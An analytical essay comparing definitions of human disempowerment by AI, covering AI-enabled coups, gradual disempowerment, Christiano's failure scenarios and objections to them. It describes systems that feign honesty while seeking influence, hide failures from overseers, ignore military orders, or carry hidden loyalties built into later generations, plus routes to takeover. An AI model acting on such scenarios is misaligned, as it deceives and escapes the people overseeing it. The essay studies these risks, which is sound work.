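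Applying the account by Chin and colleagues requires choosing an entity and a goal. Individual citizens still control many private goals, such as taking a holiday, but the electorate has lost control of goals such as building more public housing. Voters can still want the housing and parties can still promise it, so the ability to set goals survives, at least until parties stop offering what they can't deliver. The control loop works up to the election but fails at the intervention stage, because the result doesn't change the budget. The government has the legal authority to change the plans but never uses it, so it lacks effective variety. If any change would cause shortages, the government lacks intrinsic variety as well.

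The government's alignment with the people has failed too. According to Chin and colleagues, voting maintains this alignment because a government that ignores the people will lose office. The threat of losing office has no effect if the next government will follow the same plans. Chin and colleagues also point out that opinion changes continuously while elections come only every few years. More frequent elections might help with that problem, but they wouldn't help here, because ministers would first need another way to run the ports and the power grid.

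Even if the plans happen to include the housing that voters want, the voters aren't in control of that goal, because they would have got the housing however they voted. In another country, policy might stay the same for decades because the voters like it and keep re-electing the government responsible. Those voters are in control if a different vote would have produced a different policy. So a record of elections without changes in policy doesn't by itself establish disempowerment, which depends on what would happen if the voters changed their minds.

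The accounts may conflict in the case of a benevolent ruler. An AI system might be able to overrule any human decision but never do so, leaving people to set and achieve their own goals for a century. On Pettit's view, the system dominates them throughout. On the account by Chin and colleagues, people seem to be in control, unless their achievements don't count as reliable because they depend on the system's continued restraint. An outcome-based definition that considers only people's ability to achieve their goals could therefore miss a loss of independence that some would care about a great deal.

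### Is disempowerment old and common?

One objection to such broad definitions is that they count ordinary situations as disempowerment. Most people in history had no say in who ruled them, and a single voter today rarely decides an election. Chin and colleagues accept much of this. They write that people lose control all the time, for example when they miss trains or governments lose elections, and that AI far less capable than superintelligence can already cause losses of control.

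*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses the vocabulary even more widely, defining "situational disempowerment" so that it can occur in a single conversation with an AI assistant. It covers users who end up with a distorted view of reality, or with value judgments or actions that aren't authentically their own. For example, someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest might, without noticing the pressure, adopt the view that economic needs should come before the environment. The definition concerns only what happens to the user in that situation, so they may keep all their underlying capacities. Because "disempowerment" can describe both this conversation and the end of human self-government, the word alone can't identify a catastrophe.

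A more radical objection is that people never had control and so can't lose it. Chin and colleagues discuss a version by the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who hold that social systems follow their own internal logic, so outsiders can disturb them but never command them. Watson and Brezovec recommend observing how a system works and shaping the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing every sheep. Their example on the scale of humanity is the ozone layer. People detected that it was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and saw it gradually recover. Humanity does have some control over its circumstances, though it may be weak and intermittent.

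The main reply to the objection that the definition is too broad is that control comes in levels and degrees. A lorry driver who skids may briefly lose control of the vehicle and still deliver the goods on time. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, Chin and colleagues argue, the passengers would probably have reached New York if there had been enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation. People can often recover from a loss of control at one level if they keep control at a higher one. Missing a train is a small loss because the passenger can take another. The loss is much more serious in the country with ineffective elections, because the voters have lost a means of correcting other failures.

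Sienicki and Sienicki describe effective human agency at time t as a quantity H(t) between 0 and 1, where 0 means no meaningful agency and 1 means strong human influence, though they don't offer this as a calibrated scale. High agency requires a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. It doesn't require people to supervise every action or understand every machine. A medieval peasantry and a modern electorate could both lie between the extremes, and a future population could still fall below both. Bales also avoids using perfect control as the standard, because he compares the influence people have with the influence they would otherwise have had.

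The objection that disempowerment is nothing new also applies more to some of Bales's forms than to others. Slavery is domination and famine can be incapacitation, and both have been common. But slaves had human masters, and even the worst empires had human rulers. If no human, elected or not, had much influence over where civilization was going, that would be new, or at least a far more extreme form of any drift that markets and technology already cause.

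Levels and degrees make the definition less trivial but harder to apply. An analyst who calls disempowerment a catastrophe must specify which decisions matter and how little influence over them is too little. Sienicki and Sienicki set no universal threshold and leave open how influence is distributed among people.

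## Whose loss counts, and when it is permanent

How people share influence matters most when a few of them could hold nearly all of it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider in *AI-enabled coups* how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that even established democracies are at risk.

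### A few people ruling everyone else

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues argue that a ruler could end this dependence by replacing these people with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI project could also make its systems secretly loyal to him while they appeared to serve the law, and each generation of systems could build the same loyalty into the next. The danger grows if only a few people have access to the best AI for designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy. They might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

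In one fictional example, Nathan Reeves runs the American government's AI project in 2030 and replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer to him. On the advice of one of these systems, he has all later ones built with a hidden loyalty to him, which no outside organization can detect. The military then deploys drones and tanks that run on these later systems. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

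These systems deceive the army that uses them, but they do what Reeves designed them to do, so a definition based on misaligned power-seeking excludes the coup. Whether an outcome-based definition includes it depends on what "humanity" means.

If "humanity" means the species, it loses its power only when no human has much influence. Bales understands disenfranchisement this way, and in this sense humanity keeps its power under Reeves's dictatorship because Reeves is human. But "humanity" can also mean nearly everyone, as it does in Carlsmith's argument. In that sense, humanity loses its power under Reeves, because everyone outside his circle does. Carlsmith's argument excludes the dictatorship because of how that power is lost. He classes nations and companies as human agents, though not necessarily harmless ones, so his argument would not treat rule by a state as rule by AI.

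Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that economic debate about AI often concentrates on the risk that a small group of people will gain too much power. They urge more attention to the possibility that AI systems will gain power at the expense of humans in general. Nearly everyone loses influence in both cases, but humanity as a whole loses it only in the second.

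"Nearly everyone" is a vague threshold. An online commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a government could control the most powerful AI without a coup, leaving everyone outside its country with no say. If that country were the United States and it remained a democracy, about 4% of the world's people would share power over the rest.

The discussion also raised the case of a figurehead. Suppose misaligned AI systems help a man seize a country and let him believe he is in charge, because a human leader is convenient in international politics, but the systems are practically certain to end up in control. Classified by mechanism, this is misaligned power-seeking and Reeves's coup is not, though the two could look the same from outside. If disempowerment means that nearly everyone loses influence, the country's population is disempowered on the day of the coup, whoever is really in charge.

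The wider meaning suits a definition based on outcomes, because Reeves's subjects have no more say under him than they would under a machine. It is therefore better to use "human disempowerment" when nearly everyone loses power, and "disempowerment of the species" when no human keeps much influence.

Whether a human ruler would be better than an AI one is a separate question. The announcement of *AI-enabled coups* suggests that one person's rule over the whole world might be even worse than an AI takeover, but it also allows, for the sake of argument, that a human takeover is only a tenth as bad. From that figure, one commenter drew the uncomfortable conclusion that making a human takeover more likely is worthwhile whenever the chance of an AI takeover exceeds 10%. This assumes that a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value, that an AI takeover would destroy all of it, and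 that the first would prevent the second.

Another participant replied that someone plotting a coup has to trust AI systems to seize power for him, which gives misaligned systems an easy chance to keep it. If the systems hand him power, they were probably fairly well aligned, so an AI takeover was already unlikely. A successful coup would therefore mostly replace futures in which nobody took over, and would prevent much less harm than the commenter's calculation assumes.

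Under the wider meaning, most subjects of past empires were also disempowered. If an AI-backed dictatorship is a different kind of event, that is probably because it could be permanent.

### Which futures remain possible

According to Kulveit and colleagues, even the worst past societies relied on people, so those people kept some influence, and societies that failed to meet their basic needs eventually collapsed. An AI-backed ruler might escape both limits. Strikes would achieve little if AI systems could do the strikers' work, and the ruler could even replace his own supporters with AI. This is a reason to expect such a regime to last, though rival countries might still bring it down. Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone seeking to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the leading AI country.

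Whether a loss is permanent depends on which futures are still possible, so describing people's present influence can't establish it. Two countries could both have AI systems running the power grid, the ports and the courts. In one, engineers practise running the grid by hand every month, and parliament can replace any of the systems. In the other, the last engineers who could do this retired a generation ago, and the systems control the factories that make spare parts. People in both countries may have equally little influence today, but only those in the first could readily regain power.

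The quantity H(t), which Sienicki and Sienicki use for effective human agency at a given time, describes only the present. They pair it with a probability,

Q = P(not E | F),

where F is some hazardous process, such as the wholesale delegation of government decisions, and E is the permanent loss of meaningful human agency. Q is therefore the probability that people avoid permanent loss, given that the process occurs.

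H and Q can differ widely. A country under military occupation has little agency, but its prospects are good if its allies are winning the war. A generation that still makes every important decision has a high H, but its Q is low if it is about to install systems that nobody will be able to remove.

Neither number shows that a permanent loss has happened. If Q is 0.05, a forecaster thinks there is a 95% chance that people will lose their agency for good. If people lose it and later recover it, the forecast may have been reasonable, but the loss was not permanent. If they haven't recovered it by a certain date, showing that the loss is permanent still requires evidence about why they couldn't recover it later. Sienicki and Sienicki also insist on a time horizon, because avoiding permanent loss in a model that runs to 2100 is different from avoiding it in one that runs for a million years.

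It is also hard to decide which futures count as possible. Carlsmith raises this problem for Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which depends on humanity's potential and so on the futures still open to it. A totalitarian ruler could choose to create a wonderful future, in the same sense that Carlsmith could choose to jump out of a window. If such unlikely choices count as open futures, even a perfect tyranny may leave humanity's potential intact. The catastrophe could instead be defined as a large fall in the expected value of the future, but then bad news could qualify, such as learning that the universe is much smaller than people thought.

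Disempowerment partly avoids this problem because it concerns what people can do for themselves. A prisoner doesn't have a means of escape just because the guard could open the door. Similarly, people have no realistic means of regaining power if the only way is for their ruler to give it back. If the ruler does give it back, the loss wasn't permanent, but the people had no grounds for counting on that.

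The forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* calls "permanent" and "unrecoverable" states a superfluous concept. It cites Ord's view that even an unrecoverable dystopia must end eventually. Ord considers such a dystopia existential because humanity would come out of it much more likely than before to collapse or die out, and less likely to fulfil its potential. This is a good objection if the aim is to measure damage to the long-term future, since a tyranny that lasted a thousand years and then fell could do more damage than one that never ended but governed mildly. It is weaker if the aim is to say whether people have lost their power for good, because people who overthrow a tyrant after a thousand years can again decide what to do about their prospects, even if those are poor.

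### Taking, lending and giving away

People may lose influence because somebody takes it, or they may lend it or give it away. A parliament that lets an AI system set interest rates but can dismiss the system by a vote has made a revocable delegation. Sienicki and Sienicki do not count this as disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, can replace the system and have institutions able to change the terms.

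A right to dismiss the system has little practical value to a company that would go bankrupt by exercising it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects competition to punish anyone who keeps humans in charge of decisions that AI would make better than they do. He also warns that some steps cannot be undone, and that making extremely capable systems generally available could drastically reduce people's later options. A delegation could therefore become irrevocable without anyone deciding that it should.

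People can also be forced to agree. Carlsmith imagines a misaligned system that has made so many copies of itself that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. They might agree to share power with it instead. That would not be a handover, because they couldn't realistically have refused. He also doubts the compromise would last, since a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power.

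Carlsmith restricts his argument to imposed disempowerment because he doesn't assume that humans should always keep power. He denies that they have a deep right to power over the AI systems they build. Some of those systems may be moral patients, whose interests matter for their own sake, and may eventually have just claims to autonomy and political rights. People currently have little idea how to identify such systems. He therefore wants humans to keep control at least until they understand what is at stake.

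This is a reason to prefer revocable arrangements, at least for now, because people could undo them if they later changed their minds about the moral status of AI. But if the systems are moral patients, revocability has a moral drawback, because a right that somebody else can cancel at will offers little protection. People would be wary of an arrangement that gave them only such rights.

A willing and irrevocable handover would meet Carlsmith's concern about imposition only if the people affected had really chosen it. Suppose 60% of the world's adults vote to give an AI system final authority over every government. The handover would still be imposed on the other 40%, and on people born later who could not repeal it. Even the majority's consent would be doubtful if the system had written most of what they read before the vote.

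Under an outcome-based definition, all of them have lost their power. The vote also differs from ordinary democratic choice, in which a majority binds the minority only until a later majority changes the law.

### Could disempowerment turn out well?

Permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe only if it destroys most of what the future could have been worth, and under some common definitions it may not. Bostrom's definition concerns Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include AI. Ord says his "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agent that humans give rise to. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, another forum post, explains that the potential at stake is the potential to bring about or protect whatever turns out to be valuable, which may include the welfare of other beings. If AI systems built a flourishing civilization after humans had lost control,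 that potential might survive.

The same broad usage would make "human disempowerment" useless, because an AI takeover would only transfer power from one part of humanity to another. "Human" in that phrase has to mean people and their human descendants. Whether AI successors could make up for the loss is a separate question about value. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly classify human extinction as existential on the assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects. They say that anyone who allows for successors must define what would count as continuity.

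Carlsmith thinks it is a mistake to expect a good AI civilization on the grounds that sufficiently intelligent beings will discover what is right and want to do it. If a program's goal is to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not make it try to win. He takes more seriously the idea that intelligent agents might converge on cooperation because it serves their own goals. But many intelligent people have committed atrocities, and an AI system far more powerful than humans might gain little by cooperating with them. Other grounds for hope are that AI systems might be conscious and happy, satisfy many of their own preferences, or share some human values, but these are still guesses about systems that nobody has built.

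The decline of the European aristocracy is a more modest reason for optimism. Aristocrats lost relative power as industry grew, but many stayed comfortable, and most other people became better off. Humans might likewise keep their property, trade peacefully with AI systems and grow richer while a larger population of artificial minds flourished. If those minds matter morally, an impartial observer might welcome the change.

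But the aristocrats lost power to other people, under laws they still helped to make. Humans might have no such influence over the laws of an AI civilization. Owning property might not preserve human influence either. Suppose humans start with 99% of the world's wealth and earn 3% a year, while AI systems start with 1% and earn 10%. If everyone reinvests everything, humans will be about 19 times richer after a century, but their share of total wealth will have fallen to about 12%.

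Kulveit and colleagues consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards ends it chose. In their example, the economy spends almost everything on vast computations for purposes irrelevant to humans. Someone who thought those purposes valuable might disagree about the size of the loss.

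A benevolent AI steward is a harder case, because it would govern for people's benefit. Defenders can point out that human governments start wars and neglect the poor, and that a steward might do neither. One reply is that people have reason to govern themselves even if someone else would do it better. Most adults would object if their parents took permanent charge of their marriages, careers and money, however wisely the parents chose. But many people would accept less self-government to escape a famine or a nuclear war. Carlsmith's position only partly supports the case for self-government, because he leaves open that people might choose to give up some power.

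A second reply is that people would have no safeguard if the steward went wrong. Suppose it has a 1% chance in each century of going irreversibly wrong, perhaps because its makers misunderstood what people value. Over ten thousand years, the chance that this happens is about 63%. People governing themselves might do worse over the same period, but they could correct many of their mistakes. Under a steward they couldn't remove, they would depend on it to notice its own mistakes.

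Participants in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* disagreed about whether people should be able to make such corrections. One argued that AI should remain adjustable by humans, because nobody can go back if the values built into an all-powerful system prove terrible. Another argued that systems need their own values to refuse a dictator's orders. Both have a point, since someone like Reeves could exploit a system that anyone in charge can redirect, and a system that nobody can redirect may preserve its makers' errors forever. Spreading the authority to redirect it among many people and institutions might reduce both dangers, though it would make correction slower.

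Mowshowitz accepts that handing the future to AI need not end in disaster, but he has yet to see a proposal that he expects would both avoid human extinction and preserve much of value. He thinks the chances are especially bad if people lose control unintentionally. Whether a handover to an AI steward counts as a catastrophe may also depend on when we judge it. Greaves distinguishes definitions of existential catastrophe based on the prospects at the time (ex ante) from those based on what eventually happens (ex post). A reckless handover to a steward that happened to govern well could be a catastrophe by the ex ante standard but not by the ex post one, even though people would have lost the power to change course either way.

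### Four cases under both definitions

In the table, the mechanism is misaligned power-seeking and the outcome is permanent human disempowerment, meaning that nearly everyone loses influence over the future.

| Case | Does it count by mechanism? | Does it count by outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-backed dictatorship:** one person rules the world through obedient AI systems | No. It would count if the systems were misaligned and using the ruler as a figurehead. | Yes, if the ruled have no realistic way to regain power. The species is not disempowered while the ruler is really in charge. |
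| **Revocable delegation:** governments let AI systems make major decisions but can replace them | No, unless the systems seek more power than people meant to give them | No, as long as people could really take the decisions back |
| **Willing irrevocable handover:** people who could have refused give AI systems final authority for good | No, if the systems only accept what people give them | Yes. Whether it is also an existential catastrophe depends on what the systems do and on the value of self-government. |
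| **Long loss later reversed:** people lose power for a thousand years and then regain it | Yes, if misaligned power-seeking caused the loss. The recovery makes no difference. | No, because the loss was not permanent. It could still be an existential catastrophe if it ruined humanity's later prospects. |

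## Gradual routes to disempowerment

People could lose their power over the future even if no person or machine set out to take it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an early account of how this might happen in his 2019 post *What failure looks like*. He imagined a world where people use AI widely but haven't solved "intent alignment", the problem of building systems that try to do what their users want. He thought two processes were more likely to cause failure in such a world than the stereotypical single powerful, malicious system that catches its creators by surprise.

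### Measurable goals and influence-seeking

Part I is about the gap between what people want and what they can measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether he has decided well. Similar gaps separate reducing reported crime from preventing crime, and wealth on paper from effective control over resources. Machine learning is good at finding strategies that raise a measured score, so Christiano expects it to widen these gaps.

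A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might begin by solving more crimes. Later its systems might hide failures and intimidate complainants because doing so reduced complaints faster. Companies could likewise raise their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Shareholders would still own these companies, but one who tried to spend her profits on changing the world would depend on advisers who manipulated her into thinking she had succeeded.

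For a while people would correct such problems by choosing better measures. Christiano expects that task to eventually become too complex for human reasoning, so people would hand it to AI systems that were also optimizing for a measurable target. Any countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Humans would gradually lose any real ability to influence society's course. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". Bostrom had earlier used "whimper" for his slow class of existential catastrophe.

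Part II is about systems that seek influence. Developers search through huge numbers of possible AI systems and keep whatever performs well in training. A system that sought influence would also perform well, because doing so would gain it more influence, so training might not remove it. Giving more responsibility to systems that seemed honest would reward the appearance of honesty. Such systems could do useful work for years, until society depended so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. They would then have less reason to cooperate with human institutions. Christiano guesses that the breakdown would come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when one failure would set off others. It might also come quietly, when military leaders find that automated forces ignore their orders.

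Part II belongs in Carlsmith's category of misaligned power-seeking, since its systems gain influence that nobody meant them to have and act to keep it. Part I doesn't require systems that seek power. An AI system that hides unsolved crimes is misaligned in Carlsmith's sense because its objective is faulty, but it may never try to expand its role or prevent its replacement. The two parts overlap. A system that captures a regulator to raise profits has gained power as a means to its goal, and Christiano sees no clear line between a measure that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing it. But even if none of the systems in Part I sought power, people could lose their influence because they would no longer understand what was happening or which changes would help.

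### Force at the end of a slow story

In a comment on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's wording obscured how his stories end. By then, every army that mattered would be robotic, so AI systems with bad goals would control overwhelming military force and could take everything from humanity, even if all humans united against them. As evidence of the confusion, Shulman cited a Vox article that described the first scenario as one of human irrelevance and seemed to leave out any takeover by force.

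Christiano admitted that he had been unclear about the end state, and said he had meant "influence" to include control of the military. But he thought people would lose before AI systems could win a war against a united humanity, because there are easier ways to lose. He also defended describing a world that looks peaceful in Part I. He argued that developers could probably train AI systems not to kill people, for example by having people rate videos of an action's likely results. The videos would still look fine after people had lost control in ways too complicated for them to follow. He expected an AI takeover to come soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year, and had focused on the earlier period because it was people's last chance to change the outcome.

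Shulman doubted this intermediate state was stable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align other systems and to undo things like click-maximizing social media. If they no longer had the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. He could imagine one mixed outcome that lasts, in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stay under human control.

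If Christiano is right about the timing, a gradual loss of power could be complete within a single parliamentary term. "Gradual" in this debate means that power passes in many small steps, which may follow one another quickly. Shulman's robot army would make the loss obvious, but people would already have lost their power once they could no longer reverse what was happening, so dating the catastrophe from the first use of force would place it too late.

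### When institutions stop needing people

The AI systems in Christiano's scenario have faulty objectives, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power even if each AI system did what its designers intended. They often apply the word "alignment" to whole societies, and call an economy, a culture or a state aligned if it broadly produces what people want.

In their view, most of these systems are fairly well aligned today, partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without human work and thought, so whoever is in charge has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. A king, for example, had reason to keep his peasants fed because he needed them to grow grain and serve as soldiers.

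AI could remove this dependence on people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and workers moved to others, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly all mental work. Even if nobody involved disliked people, a company that kept its human staff out of loyalty would lose business to one that didn't, and governments and armies would feel similar pressure from their rivals. Companies and governments have looked after people partly because they needed them, and AI would remove that reason. AI systems would also be better than people at supplying harmful things that markets already reward, such as addictive products.

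Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of income at about 60%. Wages give most people their spending power, and companies make what people will pay for. Suppose that total output grows tenfold, from 100 units to 1,000, while labour's share falls from 60% to 10%. Wages rise from 60 units to 100, so workers are richer as a group, but they are disempowered in relative terms because their spending influences a much smaller part of the economy. If labour's share fell to 2%, wages would drop to 20 units, a third of their original level. Without another source of income, many people might be unable to afford food or housing, which would be absolute disempowerment.

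In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of the paper, explained how the relative kind might turn into the absolute kind. At first almost everything gets cheaper, and people may live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy grows around them. Eventually land or energy runs short. An acre that houses a small group of people could instead hold computers that simulate millions of minds, and officials might come to see using it for humans as selfish. Duvenaud admits that this is one of the vaguer parts of his case and that humans might keep collecting a small rent forever.

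The 60% figure shows how much people stand to lose as workers, but at present the income that stops going to workers goes to the people who own companies. A fall in labour's share would therefore be good evidence that owners were gaining at workers' expense, but much weaker evidence that humans as a whole were losing influence to machines.

Culture depends on people to adopt and pass on beliefs and customs, and a society whose customs kept its members from working or raising children tended to shrink or change. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly critical response from 2025, praises the paper for pointing out that cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that this limit disappears once AI does the producing. AI systems could also write much of what people read, keep them company, and pass ideas to one another with no human in between. Ideas that harm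 people could then spread. One of the paper's authors later said the most worrying example was the idea that it is good to hand over as much power as possible to AI, as quickly as possible.

Kulveit and colleagues compare states that come to rely on AI with rentier states, which live mainly on income from natural resources such as oil. Rentier governments don't depend on taxing their citizens' work, so they have less reason to bargain with them or give them a say. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position. The comparison is useful because it concerns real governments, but it doesn't show that citizens must lose power. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil under the North Sea and has remained one. But even an oil-rich government needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse to act against protesters, and AI could end that need too. Elected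 politicians might keep their formal authority while AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws.

Each of these losses makes the others harder to prevent. Suppose voters want a law that keeps human judges in the courts. Companies that sell automated judges can spend their growing profits on lobbying against it and on campaigns that make human judges look slow and biased. The government is reluctant to pass the law because it depends on taxes from those companies. If the law fails, the companies grow richer and the next such law is even less likely to pass.

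But mutual reinforcement alone doesn't explain why things would get worse. The economy, culture and the state start out fairly well aligned, so they might equally help one another stay that way. Rich voters could elect a government that protected their wealth, and a culture that valued human judgment could support both. The decline has to come from competition, which simultaneously pushes companies, media and governments to replace people. The argument therefore depends on this pressure being strong and on people being unable to agree to relieve it.

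### Collapse as a different ending

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also describes a slow route to catastrophe, but hers ends in collapse. She contrasts "decisive" risks, which happen abruptly, with accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society can no longer absorb a shock. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes her main scenario, a "perfect storm": AI assistants manipulate their users, attackers exploit weaknesses in digital and biological security, surveillance grows, trust declines, economies become unstable, and people lose rights. A society might survive any one of these harms, but together they erode its ability to recover, until a chain of failures causes an irreversible collapse.

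In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, people lose their power because institutions succeed without them, and ports, power stations and ministries might run better than ever. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, they lose it because institutions fail. Such a collapse might also destroy the data centres and factories that AI systems need, leaving the survivors poor but in charge of whatever they could rebuild. They would not have lost their power for good, although they might have lost the chance of a much better future. If they could never rebuild, humans would have permanently lost the ability to shape a civilization, even though no AI system had gained it.

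### Classifying the gradual routes

An outcome-based definition already covers gradual disempowerment, but this is not evidence that it will happen. In the earlier formula, the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe belongs to the second term, P(D and not M), the probability of permanent disempowerment without misaligned power-seeking. Estimating this probability requires evidence about competition, politics and human behaviour. Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics that could supply some of that evidence, but so far they have mostly argued from incentives and historical comparisons.

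A definition based on misaligned power-seeking excludes the scenario, unless somebody stretches the term to cover institutions. Christiano's post offers a precedent, since its examples of things that seek influence include companies obsessed with growth. He says the concern is the same whether the reasoning happens inside one computer or across a whole economy. A company that uses its AI profits to weaken the laws that restrain it gains power, and it will probably resist attempts to take that power away.

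Defining the term this broadly makes it much less useful. Companies and ministries have always sought power, so it would cover a lot of ordinary politics. It would also erase Carlsmith's distinction between AI systems and human agents such as companies, which matters because engineers can test an AI system for signs that it avoids shutdown and retrain it, but they can't retrain a ministry. Even the broader term would miss cases in which no institution wants more power and each replaces its staff with AI only to keep up with the others.

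Gradual disempowerment can also fit a mechanism-based definition if it is classed as misalignment without power-seeking. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes roughly this view. It accepts that people might lose power even if no AI system explicitly sought it, but maintains that the AI would still have to be misaligned. Jan Kulveit has replied that this depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that a system does what its developer wants and approves of, he thinks gradual disempowerment doesn't require misalignment. If it means that AI reliably brings about what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, then any disempowerment people would object to involves misalignment. But this second meaning defines alignment by the outcome, so calling the scenario "misalignment" no longer identifies its cause.

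### Would people resist?

Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that gradual scenarios leave out the public. He finds that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, considers only positive feedback, which reinforces a risk. Societies also produce negative feedback, which counteracts it, because people notice a change, argue about what it means and organize against it. English textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Writers' unions have already gone on strike over AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, and Jedlička expects them to be better able to organize than earlier workers were. He imagines politics dividing between a bloc whose livelihoods depend on AI and a movement of people it has displaced.

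He also questions whether the loss would be global. The European Union has traditionally regulated markets and protected workers, China's Communist Party tightly controls its economy, and the United States leaves much more to companies. AI will probably spread through these societies at different speeds and meet different obstacles. A country that kept people in charge could serve as a refuge or an example, which would make a permanent loss everywhere less likely. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that such a country risks falling behind its competitors, as Christiano also feared.

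Jedlička's history shows that people resist new machines, but the Luddites did not stop the power loom. He acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often brief, and that a government that suppresses an uprising may come out stronger. He also allows that events might follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest interrupts them. His argument makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it does not settle who would win the conflict.

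Duvenaud partly answered this objection in his interview with Wiblin, before Jedlička's paper appeared. He argued that governments can tolerate road blockades and sit-ins today because most people have jobs and other responsibilities. If 30% or 40% of the population had unlimited free time, a state that allowed protest as freely as today would collapse, so any government would restrict protest. Governments have also had to let people move freely so that they could work, and they would no longer have that reason. Voters might keep electing politicians who promised to keep humans in charge, but competition with other countries could prevent each of them from doing so.

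This answer adds conflict to the account but makes it less gradual. A government that uses AI-run police to crush mass protests acts abruptly and deliberately, and the people who give the orders still have power, at least for a time. Economic displacement would then be the background to something close to the AI-backed dictatorship described earlier. The loss of power could still become permanent and affect nearly everyone, but it would come partly from human rulers who chose to take power.

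### Would aligned AI protect people?

Another objection is that people would have AI on their side. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few humans. Christiano's shareholder would be much harder to deceive if she had an honest adviser as capable as the ones manipulating her. People who could no longer earn wages could have AI systems invest for them, and governments could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. Critics question whether the machines' growing output would make humans less powerful as long as humans own the machines.

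One reply is that property and benefits depend on a state that enforces them. Someone who loses her savings but can still work needn't starve, but someone who lives entirely on a pension might if it stopped. As machines take over the work, more people would be in the pensioner's position, relying more heavily on the state even though it no longer needed them.

One author also pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in leading private AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A critic replied that the law would probably exclude most AI systems as well. This seems right. Such rules help explain how some humans might become much richer than others, but they don't show that AI systems would become richer than humans.

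Kulveit's more basic reply is that institutions will align their AI systems with the institutions' own interests rather than those of the people nominally in charge. He cites the British tax authority, HMRC, whose full name is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. The king once had a great deal of say over customs duties and could spend the money, but he now has almost no say over either. Citizens might end up in the king's position, as the nominal owners of an economy that collects revenue in their name. Another participant objected that British kings lost power through conflict rather than gradual administrative change. Parliament's side fought a civil war and executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. Later monarchs gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind. If the comparison holds, it supports Jedlička's expectation of conflict more than it supports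 a smooth decline.

### Disempowerment or concentration of power?

Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, two AI safety researchers who discussed the paper with its authors online, accept that it describes a real problem but doubt that the problem would be existential by itself. Greenblatt's doubt depends on the assumption that developers can align each AI system with the person it serves at little extra cost. People could then ask their systems what various laws and forms of government would lead to, and reject any that would leave humans with no power. He worries more about small groups of humans using AI to grab power.

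One of the authors replied that even perfectly faithful AI representatives might fail to solve collective problems. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it. But they might instead race to be the first to make irreversible threats, or weaker states might refuse a complicated agreement for fear of losing power under it later. He was unsure which would happen, and said his view depended on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes smarter at once.

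His closest analogy was a troop of monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some monkeys have loyal human representatives, who can see that the city's growth threatens the forest. But because the representatives spend their time working for the monkeys, they create less wealth than other humans and gradually become a small, weak constituency. Even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell their land, and then the rent bankrupts them. The analogy shows how a group could lose even with loyal, honest advisers. But it also assumes much of what is in dispute, because humans, unlike the monkeys, begin by owning everything and controlling every government.

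Roger mainly asked who would end up with the money. Shareholders today usually get most of what their companies earn, and can spend it on art if they want. He could see how AI might make a few shareholders or politicians enormously powerful, but not how all of them would lose out together. He asked for a simple story in which each step was plausible and the power ended up with AI systems whose values no human shared.

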